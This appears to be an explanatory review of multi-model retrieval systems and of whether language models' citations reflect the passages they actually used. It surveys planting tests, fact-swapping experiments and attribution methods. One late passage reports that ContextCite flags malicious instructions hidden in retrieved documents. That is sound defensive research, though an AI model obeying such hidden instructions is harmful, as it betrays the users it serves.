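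Removing bad citations does not necessarily remove bad answers. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Arif and colleagues, 2026) describes a system entered in TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-4.1 mini extracted claims from the retrieved documents, along with the evidence for each, and every claim became a sentence of the answer. GPT-4.1 mini then checked the citations, and the program deleted those the model judged to give no support.

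By the team's own assessment, deleting citations that didn't support their sentences raised citation precision from 0.725 to 0.926. Citation recall stayed at 0.731, because a sentence scores zero whether its citation is useless or missing. The program kept the sentences whose citations it deleted, so 24.3 per cent of the final text units had no citation. The answers looked better sourced but were no more accurate, since their wording had not changed. To make them more accurate, the program would have had to delete or rewrite the unsupported sentences. The paper also has no single-model baseline, so it doesn't show whether using two models to extract claims helped.

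### When every member reads the same false page

Checking citations before voting fails when all the members rely on the same false source. Suppose the search in the Mont Blanc example misses passage 1 and returns the inaccurate travel page. All five members answer Saussure and cite the page accurately. Every citation passes, and the wrong answer wins five votes to none. The members make the same mistake because they share a document, even if they were trained differently.

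Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that every member repeats a false page and cites it correctly on 20 per cent of questions, while the other questions are unchanged. Five members with a citation check are then right on about 69 per cent of all questions, down from 86 per cent. Adding members can't raise this above 80 per cent.

Agreement also becomes misleading. On an ordinary question, the chance that all five members give the right answer with a citation that passes is 0.48⁵, or 2.5 per cent. On a question with a false page, all five always give the same false answer with a citation that passes. About nine in ten of the unanimous, fully cited answers would be false. This is an extreme case, because real models won't follow a false page every time, but a program still shouldn't treat unanimous citations as proof.

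Giving members the same documents can make their answers more alike, even if the documents are accurate. In the biomedical test by Yeginbergen and colleagues, 81.8 per cent of citations pointed to the first two of five documents. Members that receive the same documents in the same order may therefore rely on the same two. Shuffling the order for each member takes almost no extra work and might make their errors less correlated.

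A stronger remedy is to give the members different documents. *Speculative RAG* (2024) proposed an early version. A small model writes several drafts, each from a different subset of the retrieved documents, and a larger model chooses between them. A page with false information then affects only some of the drafts. But a draft may miss the right answer if none of its documents contain it, so this method works best when several of the retrieved documents do.

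Different documents can also contain the same text. Irankhah and colleagues cite an estimate that 39.6% of the documents in the TREC collection have a duplicate. Their program treats two documents as duplicates if their first 200 characters match, or if their first 1,200 characters share at least 90% of their words. This test catches copies but misses a page that retells a false story in new words.

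A false page is most likely to mislead a model when it repeats a mistake the model was already likely to make. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave models a suggested answer from an outside source, such as a calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 (the correct answer is 127). Across twelve models, wrong suggestions were more persuasive if the model had already assigned them a high probability. The same evidence could also help weaker models and harm stronger ones.

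On one set of logic problems, models that correctly rejected a suggestion when asked to judge it still went on to use it 93 to 100 per cent of the time. A program should therefore drop a model's vote when a check fails, instead of passing the result back to the model and relying on it to change its answer.

### Can models tell repetition from new evidence?

An ensemble may have one model read all the members' answers and write the final one. That model needs to detect whether five reports come from five sources or from one. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested this in *What Counts as Evidence?* with invented situations in which reports conflict, nobody has verified the truth, and the text states where each report comes from. They made three successive changes and measured how far each shifted the model's choice between two answers, in percentage points. Their main comparison used 300 situations.

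| Model | Repeating a report | Adding a second messenger with the same record | Giving that messenger a separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | −2.7 | 7.3 | 34.0 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | −1.3 | 3.0 | 32.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

The two smaller models did fairly well here. Repetition hardly affected them, a second messenger affected them slightly, and a separate record affected them a lot. Qwen3.5 2B and 4B were too unreliable to test properly, since only 21 per cent of the 2B model's replies and 46 per cent of the 4B model's were valid.

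The same models were much less sensitive to independence in another part of the study, which varied the sources' past accuracy and the quality of the evidence at the same time. Separate records shifted the choices of Qwen3.5 9B by 13.7 points and those of InternVL3.5 8B by 0.9. Qwen3.5 9B identified the source with the better track record 87 per cent of the time, but swapping the two sources' track records shifted its choices by 0.3 points, compared with 20.8 for changing the order of the reports.

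Clear instructions for weighing evidence can help. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 9B a list of the sources and their origins, and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised the effect of a separate record from 36 to 58 points. The rule did not make the model use the sources' past accuracy. A developer would also have to work out which documents share an origin, and web pages often don't include that information.

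A program that counts votes doesn't account for any of this unless someone builds it in. It could count sources as well as members. If four members cite the travel page for Saussure and one cites the history of mountaineering for a different answer, Saussure wins four to one, but each answer has only one source. The program could then search again before publishing anything.

### What have ensembles achieved with documents?

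Chen and colleagues ran the most relevant test for small models. They gave the same documents to Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Mistral 7B, and a fourth model used the three answers to write a final one. The group's average score was 39.2 when Llama 3.1 8B wrote the final answer and 38.2 when Qwen2.5 7B did. The best single model scored 35.6, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.7 when it worked alone from the same documents.

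The group made four model calls per question and each baseline made one. Since the researchers did not run the best model four times, extra computing could explain some of the gain. They did not require or check citations.

In another experiment, the same researchers combined several complete search-and-answer systems built on the same small model, either by writing a new answer or by choosing one of the existing answers. Writing a new answer scored 52.4 with Llama 3 8B and 55.1 with Qwen2.5 7B, while choosing an existing one scored 41.4 and 48.2. The best single systems scored 51.7 and 49.3. This is a difficulty for ensembles that cite, because the more accurate method is the one that calls for a second citation check. The researchers also give a theoretical argument that combining systems adds useful information, but it assumes that the documents don't contradict each other, which excludes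 cases like the false page about Saussure.

Besrour, He and colleagues (2025), in *RAGentA*, used one model, Falcon 3 10B, in four roles:

1. The model answers the question from each of 20 retrieved documents separately.
2. It judges whether each document is relevant, and the program drops the weakest.
3. It writes an answer from the remaining documents, with a citation after each claim.
4. It looks for parts of the question that the answer has missed, and searches again if necessary.

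On 500 artificial questions, a judge model scored the system's answers 0.835 for correctness, on a scale from −1 to 2, and scored answers from a single prompt with the same initial documents 0.826. The system had a clearer advantage in how well the documents supported its answers, scoring 0.704 against the single prompt's 0.636 on a scale from −1 to 1. It needs about 40 model calls, while the single prompt needs one. Because the system filters documents, adds citations and searches again, the comparison can't show which of these steps helped.

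In *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026), seven models answered questions from supplied passages, and GPT-4o mini picked the answer that the passages supported best. The system won a competition with 26 teams. It scored 0.783 overall, compared with 0.748 for the best single model, GLM-4.6. Its models ranged from 7 to 357 billion parameters, apart from two of undisclosed size.

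Much of that lead came from a rule to reply "I don't have an answer" whenever a question came with no passages. Every unanswerable question in the test lacked passages, and the rule works without an ensemble. On the answerable questions, the group scored 0.785 and GLM-4.6 scored 0.782 with its best prompt. The only small model, with 7 billion parameters, supplied the chosen answer in 2 of 424 cases.

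Bondarenko and colleagues also reran this experiment with the same candidate answers, but picked one at random instead of picking the best-supported one. The comparison gives the best available estimate of what a support check adds to a group. With random picking, the score on answerable questions fell from 0.785 to 0.760. One of the score's three measures is support, which fell from 0.998 to 0.922. That fall alone would lower the score to about 0.769, so it accounts for roughly two-thirds of the difference. Picking the best-supported answer made the answers much better supported but only slightly better in other ways.

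The check did worse on vague questions, where a good reply asks the user what they mean. The group scored 0.367 on these and GLM-4.6 scored 0.381. The researchers think the judge sometimes preferred a confident answer to a request for clarification.

In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) combined three large models that answered research questions without search or documents. Another model analysed the three answers, and a separate run of that model wrote the final report. The group scored 70.98 out of 100, and its best member, Claude Opus 5, scored 70.52. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.69 to 1.61, so there may be no gain. The group also scored slightly lower than Claude Opus 5 on citation quality.

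Combining the answers tended to lose points that only one model had made. The final report met 99 per cent of the grading criteria that all three models had met, but only 51 per cent of those that only one had met. A citation that only one model finds could easily be lost in the same way.

The table compares these results. Each row uses a different scale, so only the two scores in a row are comparable.

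| Study | Group | Best comparison | Extra cost of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, three small models and a writer | 39.2 | 35.6 (best single model) | Four calls instead of one |
| Besrour and colleagues, one model in four roles | 0.835 | 0.826 (single prompt) | About 40 calls instead of one |
| Bondarenko and colleagues, answerable questions | 0.785 | 0.782 (best single model) | Seven models and a judge instead of one model |
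| Wu and colleagues, no documents | 70.98 | 70.52 (best single model) | 2.9 times the output tokens |

The group of only small models of similar ability gained the most. That fits the earlier evidence that weak members contribute little to a group that has a much stronger one. The single model did not have the same amount of computing as the group in any of the four comparisons.

### The missing experiment

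To find out whether requiring citations makes a group more accurate, researchers need to test four systems with the same questions and documents. The percentages here are invented.

| | No citations required | Citations required |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 64% | 66% |
| Several models | 68% | 74% |

In this example, requiring citations adds 2 points for one model and 6 for the group. The 4-point difference is the extra benefit of combining citations with a group. If citations added 2 points in both cases, a developer could judge each feature separately.

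No published experiment seems to compare all four systems. Chen and colleagues compared one model with several, but without citations. *SelfCite* compares answers with and without citations, but from one model at a time. The ArchEHR-QA teams compared single models with groups that had to select evidence, but scored the choice of sentences rather than the accuracy of the answers.

The systems should all use the same total number of tokens, including the checker's. Cited answers are longer. If a plain answer takes 200 tokens and a cited one takes 280, five models that cite write as many tokens as seven that don't. The single model should use its tokens to answer each question repeatedly, with a vote among the answers.

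Researchers could separate the effect of asking for citations from the effect of rejecting bad answers by counting the citing systems' votes twice, once with all the votes and once with only those that pass the citation check. They should report how many questions each system answers as well as how often it is right, because a strict check can raise accuracy simply by rejecting answers to hard questions. Some questions should come with a page containing false information, to measure how often the check accepts a mistake that several models share.

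The test would have to be large. With 1,000 questions and accuracy around 70 per cent, the standard error of the extra benefit is about

√(4 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 2.9 percentage points

if the four results vary independently. An extra benefit of 4 points could then easily be chance. Using the same questions for every system should reduce the error, but researchers would probably still need several thousand questions to detect an effect of this size.

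## Does a citation show what the model relied on?

A citation is weak evidence of what a model relied on. In one recent test, models took between 1 and 16 per cent of their claims from memory instead of the passages, and the larger models usually cited a passage for those claims anyway. Researchers can estimate what a model used by changing its documents or examining its internal activity, but no method yet reliably identifies unfaithful citations. The experiments below all test one model at a time.

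### Right for the wrong reason

Wallat and colleagues illustrate post-rationalisation with a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany. The model is given two documents. Document 1 states that Berlin is the capital, while document 2 says only that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model answers from memory, it might cite document 1 because the text matches its answer. That citation is correct but not faithful, like member B's in the Mont Blanc example. The model might also cite document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears there, and that citation would be both unfaithful and incorrect.

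A support check can catch the citation of the nightlife document but not the post-rationalised citation of document 1. To detect the latter, researchers have to change the documents and see how the model responds. Wallat and colleagues suggest two tests. In the first, researchers change the relevant fact in the cited document, and the model should change its answer or find other grounds for it. In the second, they add irrelevant text, and if the answer stays the same, the citation should too.

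Some systems write the answer first and then search for sources, so their citations cannot show what the model relied on. Schreieder and colleagues found this design in 18 per cent of the approaches that use outside documents.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested whether irrelevant text could attract a citation:

1. A model answers a question from retrieved passages and cites them.
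2. The researchers copy a few words of a cited statement to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers the question again.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that statement.

The copied words, such as "Emperor penguin", contain no fact on their own, so they should not change the citations of a model that cites what it used. The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents. It cited the altered passage 12 per cent of the time when they chose it at random, 57 per cent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent when the model had already cited it for something else.

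These figures cover only the cases where the same statement appeared in the new answer, which were 63 to 70 per cent of cases. If all cases were counted, the 12 per cent would fall to about 9 per cent and the 57 per cent to between 36 and 40 per cent.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a small model, Qwen2.5 7B. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

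When the researchers planted four words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the citation moved for 14.0 per cent of claims on Natural Questions, 9.1 per cent on QAMPARI, 14.8 per cent on HAGRID and 2.9 per cent on RAGTruth. The first three sets of questions use Wikipedia, and their combined rate is 12.9 per cent, or about one claim in eight, slightly lower than the one in seven that Khan and Bhuyan report. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, and the researchers don't know which of these differences explains its lower rate.

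### What would happen without the planted words?

A model might cite an altered passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compared each result with a control, the same input without those words:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage, words planted) − P(cites the passage, no words planted)

They tried planting the words in three kinds of passage. The table shows the range of results for Qwen2.5 7B on the four datasets.

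| Where they planted the words | Cited with the words | Cited without the words | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passage that the model had not cited for the claim | 3–15% | 0% | +3 to +15 |
| Passage taken from another question | 2–11% | 0–1% | +2 to +11 |
| Passage that the model had already cited for another claim | 79–90% | 100% | −10 to −21 |

For passages that the original answer did not cite for the claim, the control rate is zero by construction. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model would repeat its original answer because it always chose the most likely next fragment.

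The rates in the bottom row, 79 to 90 per cent, are high because of how the researchers selected the passages. They used only passages that the model had already cited somewhere in its answer, then counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, so the rate would have been 100 per cent without any planting. When they counted only citations attached to the claim they had copied from, planting moved 11 to 20 per cent of them.

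The missing control probably doesn't explain why Wallat and colleagues found a rate as high as 57 per cent, because that figure also came from passages the model had not cited. The two studies used different models, prompts and ways of counting, and any of these could have contributed.

### What the planting test can't show

The test measures how easily a few words can attract a citation, not how often a model answers from memory. In the Mont Blanc example, member B answers from memory and cites passage 1 because it agrees with that answer. If someone copied "Balmat and Paccard reached" into the passage on geology, B might still cite passage 1, which is a much better match. B would then pass the test even though its citation was post-rationalised.

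A model can also fail the test after reading the right passage. It might take its answer from passage 1, then choose a citation by looking for matching words and cite the wrong passage.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage may instead be following the instruction to cite the text in front of it, since the words they planted there give the passage part of the answer. They did not check a sample by hand to see how often this explanation was reasonable. They also put the words at the end of the passage in every case, and a model may be especially likely to notice them there.

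### Does training for correct answers help?

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, models trained to look up information before answering. All three started as Qwen2.5 7B and received rewards for correct answers, so the comparison shows whether this kind of training also makes citations more faithful. The table gives the percentage of claims whose citation moved to a previously uncited passage.

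| Dataset | Qwen2.5 7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents clearly improved. The only statistically clear difference was that R-Search did 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). The likely reason is that the rewards ignored citations, so an agent that gave the right answer was not penalised for citing the wrong passage.

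The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, enough to halve the rate on Natural Questions, so it could have missed a smaller benefit from the training. The researchers also turned off the agents' own searches and gave every model the same five passages, which made the comparison fair but didn't match how the agents were trained. Search-R1 declined to answer 42 per cent of the Natural Questions, compared with 30 per cent for the original model, and may have skipped questions on which its citations would have been worse.

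### Changing the facts in the passages

A more direct test is to change the fact itself. In the Mont Blanc example, a researcher could replace 1786 with 1812 throughout the passages and ask the question again. The model followed the passages if it answers 1812 and used its memory if it still answers 1786.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this test on 800 questions per model, mostly with dates. They kept only the answers that contained a number they could change, and discarded those that gave neither the old number nor the new one.

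| Model | Claims that came from memory | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

The smallest models relied on memory least, probably because they remember fewer facts. The model family also matters, since Llama 3.1 8B relied on memory about twice as often as Qwen2.5 7B. The four larger models added citations to 89 to 100 per cent of their claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages. These citations could not have supported the claims from memory, because the researchers had changed the number in every passage.

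These rates depend on how believable the new date is. Qwen2.5 7B kept the old date 4.6 per cent of the time when the new one was 2 to 5 years from the original, 8.2 per cent when it was 18 to 40 years away, and 16.3 per cent when it was 120 to 200 years away. When the new date is absurd, the model may have processed the passage and reasonably rejected the date, so the lowest rate is probably the best estimate of how often the model ignores a passage that looks normal.

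In about a quarter of all its answers, Qwen2.5 14B gave the altered date, mentioned the real one and warned that the source might be wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages. Such warnings were very rare in smaller models.

A small oversight in the test can greatly affect the results. In an earlier version, the researchers changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the correct year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent.

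### Can a support check find these claims?

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether an entailment model could tell which claims came from memory. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, it ranked them correctly about 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. They conclude that support checks can't detect post-rationalisation because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer.

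That argument is sound for ordinary documents, but it doesn't explain this result. The researchers had removed the remembered number from every passage, so the cited passage did not agree with the claim. The entailment model should have detected the mismatch but didn't. For Qwen2.5 7B, a plain text search would have worked far better. None of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the number they stated, while 96.5 per cent of the cited claims from the passages did. The experiment therefore also shows that entailment models check numbers poorly.

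### Removing a passage

Another way to estimate what a model used is to remove a passage and measure how much less likely its answer becomes. The model doesn't have to write anything new. A program feeds it the original answer and reads off the probability the model assigns to those words. The score for a passage is

score = ln P(answer, all passages) − ln P(answer, that passage removed)

This method is called leave-one-out. It fails when two passages contain the same information. Suppose the search for Mont Blanc returns both a history of mountaineering and an encyclopedia article with the correct date, and the model gives these probabilities:

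| Passages in the input | Probability of answering 1786 |
|---|---|
| Both | 95% |
| Only the history | 95% |
| Only the encyclopedia article | 95% |
| Neither | 30% |

Removing either passage alone changes nothing, because the model can use the other one. Both scores are ln(0.95 / 0.95) = 0, so neither passage appears to matter. But removing both gives ln(0.95 / 0.30) = 1.15, which shows that the model needed at least one of them.

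Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce this problem by removing many random combinations of sources, usually sentences:

1. A program keeps or removes each source at random, with equal probability.
2. It measures the probability of the original answer and converts it to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
3. It repeats this at least 32 times.
4. It finds the set of weights, one per source, that best predicts the log-odds from the sources that remain. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sources.

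In the example, the log-odds are 2.94 when at least one passage remains and −0.85 when both are gone. The average is therefore 2.94 with the history present. With the history absent, the encyclopedia article is there half the time, so the average is (2.94 − 0.85) / 2 = 1.05. The difference gives the history a weight of about 1.9, before the adjustment that pushes weights towards zero. The encyclopedia article gets the same weight. ContextCite's weights show that both passages matter, but not whether the model originally used one or both.

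The method works less well when more passages repeat the same fact. If five passages give the same date, each one matters only when the other four are missing, which happens in one of every 16 random combinations, so each passage's weight drops from 1.9 to about 0.24. An ensemble that searches the web will often have this problem, because many pages repeat the same facts.

A well-known fact causes a similar difficulty. If the model is 95 per cent likely to answer 1786 without any passages, every weight is zero. ContextCite would attribute the answer to none of the passages, even if the model had read the date in the history.

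Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 removals, it was at least as good as the alternatives they tried, and usually better, at identifying the sentences whose removal made the answer less likely. One alternative, which used attention (the mechanism by which a model gives some words more weight than others), worked almost as well for Llama 3 8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. These tests measure how well a method predicts the effect of removing text, and that effect may not match what the model used when all the text was there.

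Removal scores are more clearly useful for finding text that has a large and unwanted effect. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in documents, ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential source in 85 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the kind of attack. It can also find a passage that a model misread. A support check would miss that passage because it doesn't support the resulting claim.

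### Looking inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it each question twice, once with a short document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other. If copying a part made the model more or less likely to open a citation bracket, that part helped to control citation.

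Many parts of the model affected whether it cited a document, and a simple match between names seemed to matter a lot. When the model was asked for the capital of Uganda, the word "Uganda" appeared in both the question and the relevant document. Early parts of the model detected this match, and later parts used it to determine whether to cite. The model's internal activity at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. This suggests that the process that determines whether the model cites may be partly separate from the one that finds the answer.

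The researchers could also change the citations without much effect on the answers. Strengthening the relevant parts by 20 per cent restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations, and weakening others removed 9 of 13 unwanted ones. But a model that cites more often doesn't necessarily cite more faithfully. On HotpotQA, which required the model to cite exactly the right documents, strengthening these parts raised its success rate only from 0.1 to 2.4 per cent.

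The main experiment used one model and one document at a time, so it tested whether the model cites, not which of several passages it cites. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces its answers, which they would need to do to show that answering and citing are separate processes.

### How accurate and expensive are these methods?

Abbas and colleagues compared several methods on the claims they had labelled by changing the facts. The table shows how often each method correctly ranked a claim from memory against one from the passages. A pass means running a text through the model once without generating a new answer.

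| Method | Passes per claim | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the model's uncertainty about the number with and without passages | 2 | 79% |
| Remove one passage at a time | One per passage, plus one | 61% |
| ContextCite | 64 | 51% (Qwen2.5 7B only) |

The most accurate method also needs the least computation. It looks only at the number in question, whereas the others average over a whole sentence, most of whose words are uninformative. The 79 per cent is optimistic, because the researchers gave the program the number to check. When it had to find the suspicious number itself, its accuracy on Qwen2.5 7B fell from 76 to 67 per cent. The test was also not entirely fair to ContextCite, which scored low. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to compare passages with each other, not with the model's memory.

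Even 79 per cent is too low for a useful warning system, because claims from memory are rare. If a missed claim is as bad as a false alarm, more than half the warnings must be right for the system to do more good than harm, and at best 45 per cent were. If a missed claim is three times as bad, only a quarter of the warnings need to be right, but the method still brought no benefit for Qwen2.5 7B.

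The main difficulty is that the method measures what a model knows rather than what it used. Qwen2.5 7B could supply 220 of the numbers without any passages. When those numbers were changed in the passages, the model gave the changed number 191 times, so in those cases it knew the original answer but did not rely on it.

Researchers have also tried to reduce the computation that removal tests need. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to approximate leave-one-out scores, such as having a smaller model discard unlikely sources first. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a simple model to predict the effects of removing sources. These methods need access to the language model's internal probabilities or attention, which developers have when they run an open model but often lack with a commercial one. Changing the facts works with any model but requires one new answer per claim.

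### Can training reward faithful citations?

*SelfCite* comes closest to rewarding a model for citing what it used. Its training favours citations that are necessary (the answer becomes less likely without the cited text) and sufficient (the answer stays likely with only that text). The method improved citation scores, but those scores measure only whether the cited text supports the answer. When Abbas and colleagues compared claims from memory with claims from the passages, necessity ranked a pair correctly 59 per cent of the time and sufficiency 67 per cent. Training a model to score well on both may therefore do little to reduce post-rationalisation.

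Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test as a penalty. During training, a program would copy words from the model's answer into an uncited passage and lower the reward if the citation moved there. This would need no judge model. They have not tried it, and a model might learn only to ignore stray words at the end of a passage. A developer would need to test the trained model another way, such as by changing the facts.

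### When does it matter?

Someone who wants to know when people first climbed Mont Blanc needs a good source, and how the model found the answer makes little difference. A reliable history of mountaineering is equally good evidence that the first ascent was in 1786 whether the model read it before answering or found it afterwards. Abbas and colleagues disagree, arguing that a passage cannot confirm a claim unless the model derived the claim from it.

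Post-rationalisation does harm such a reader when the model looks only for passages that support its answer. Suppose four passages credit Balmat and Paccard with the first ascent of Mont Blanc and one credits Saussure. A model that has already answered "Saussure" could cite the one passage that supports this and ignore the other four. The citation would pass a support check, but it would mislead the reader about the evidence as a whole.

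Faithfulness matters more to someone who needs to predict or investigate what the system does. For example, a hospital that updates a dosing guideline might expect the doses in the model's answers to change. If the model has been answering from memory while citing the guideline, it may keep giving the old dose. An investigator tracing the cause of a mistake has a similar problem, because correcting the cited document won't help if the model never relied on it.

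A faithful model isn't always more accurate. When Abbas and colleagues changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5 7B repeated the false date and cited the altered passages. A model that answered from memory would have been right. In an ensemble, the members that follow their documents completely are the most likely to repeat the same error from a false page.

### Can agreement expose post-rationalisation?

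Agreement on an answer and its source doesn't show that the members used that source. If all five members learned about Balmat and Paccard in training, they could all answer from memory and cite passage 1. They could even agree on a bad citation if they all choose passages by matching names.

A program can gather more evidence by also asking each member the question without any passages. In the test by Abbas and colleagues, there were 205 numbers that Qwen2.5 7B could not supply without help, and 2.9 per cent of its claims about them came from memory. For the 220 numbers it could supply, the share was 13.2 per cent. If most members fail without the passages but agree on an answer when given them, the passages probably produced that answer. If all the members can answer without the passages, their agreement is weak evidence of what they used.

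For those questions, a developer could change the fact in the passages and count how many members change their answers. This takes one extra answer per member, so testing a sample of questions makes more sense than testing every question users ask. The developer should test each member separately because Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B differed so much. Nobody seems to have published such a test on an ensemble.

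### Do citations make readers trust an answer more?

People trust an answer slightly more when it has citations, according to *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025). In an experiment with about 3,000 ratings, participants rated answers with one or five citations as more trustworthy than answers with none, but the number of citations explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. Five citations had no clear advantage over one, so an ensemble gains little trust by listing every source its members found.

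Participants trusted answers with randomly chosen citations less than answers with valid ones, so readers seem to notice irrelevant sources at least some of the time.
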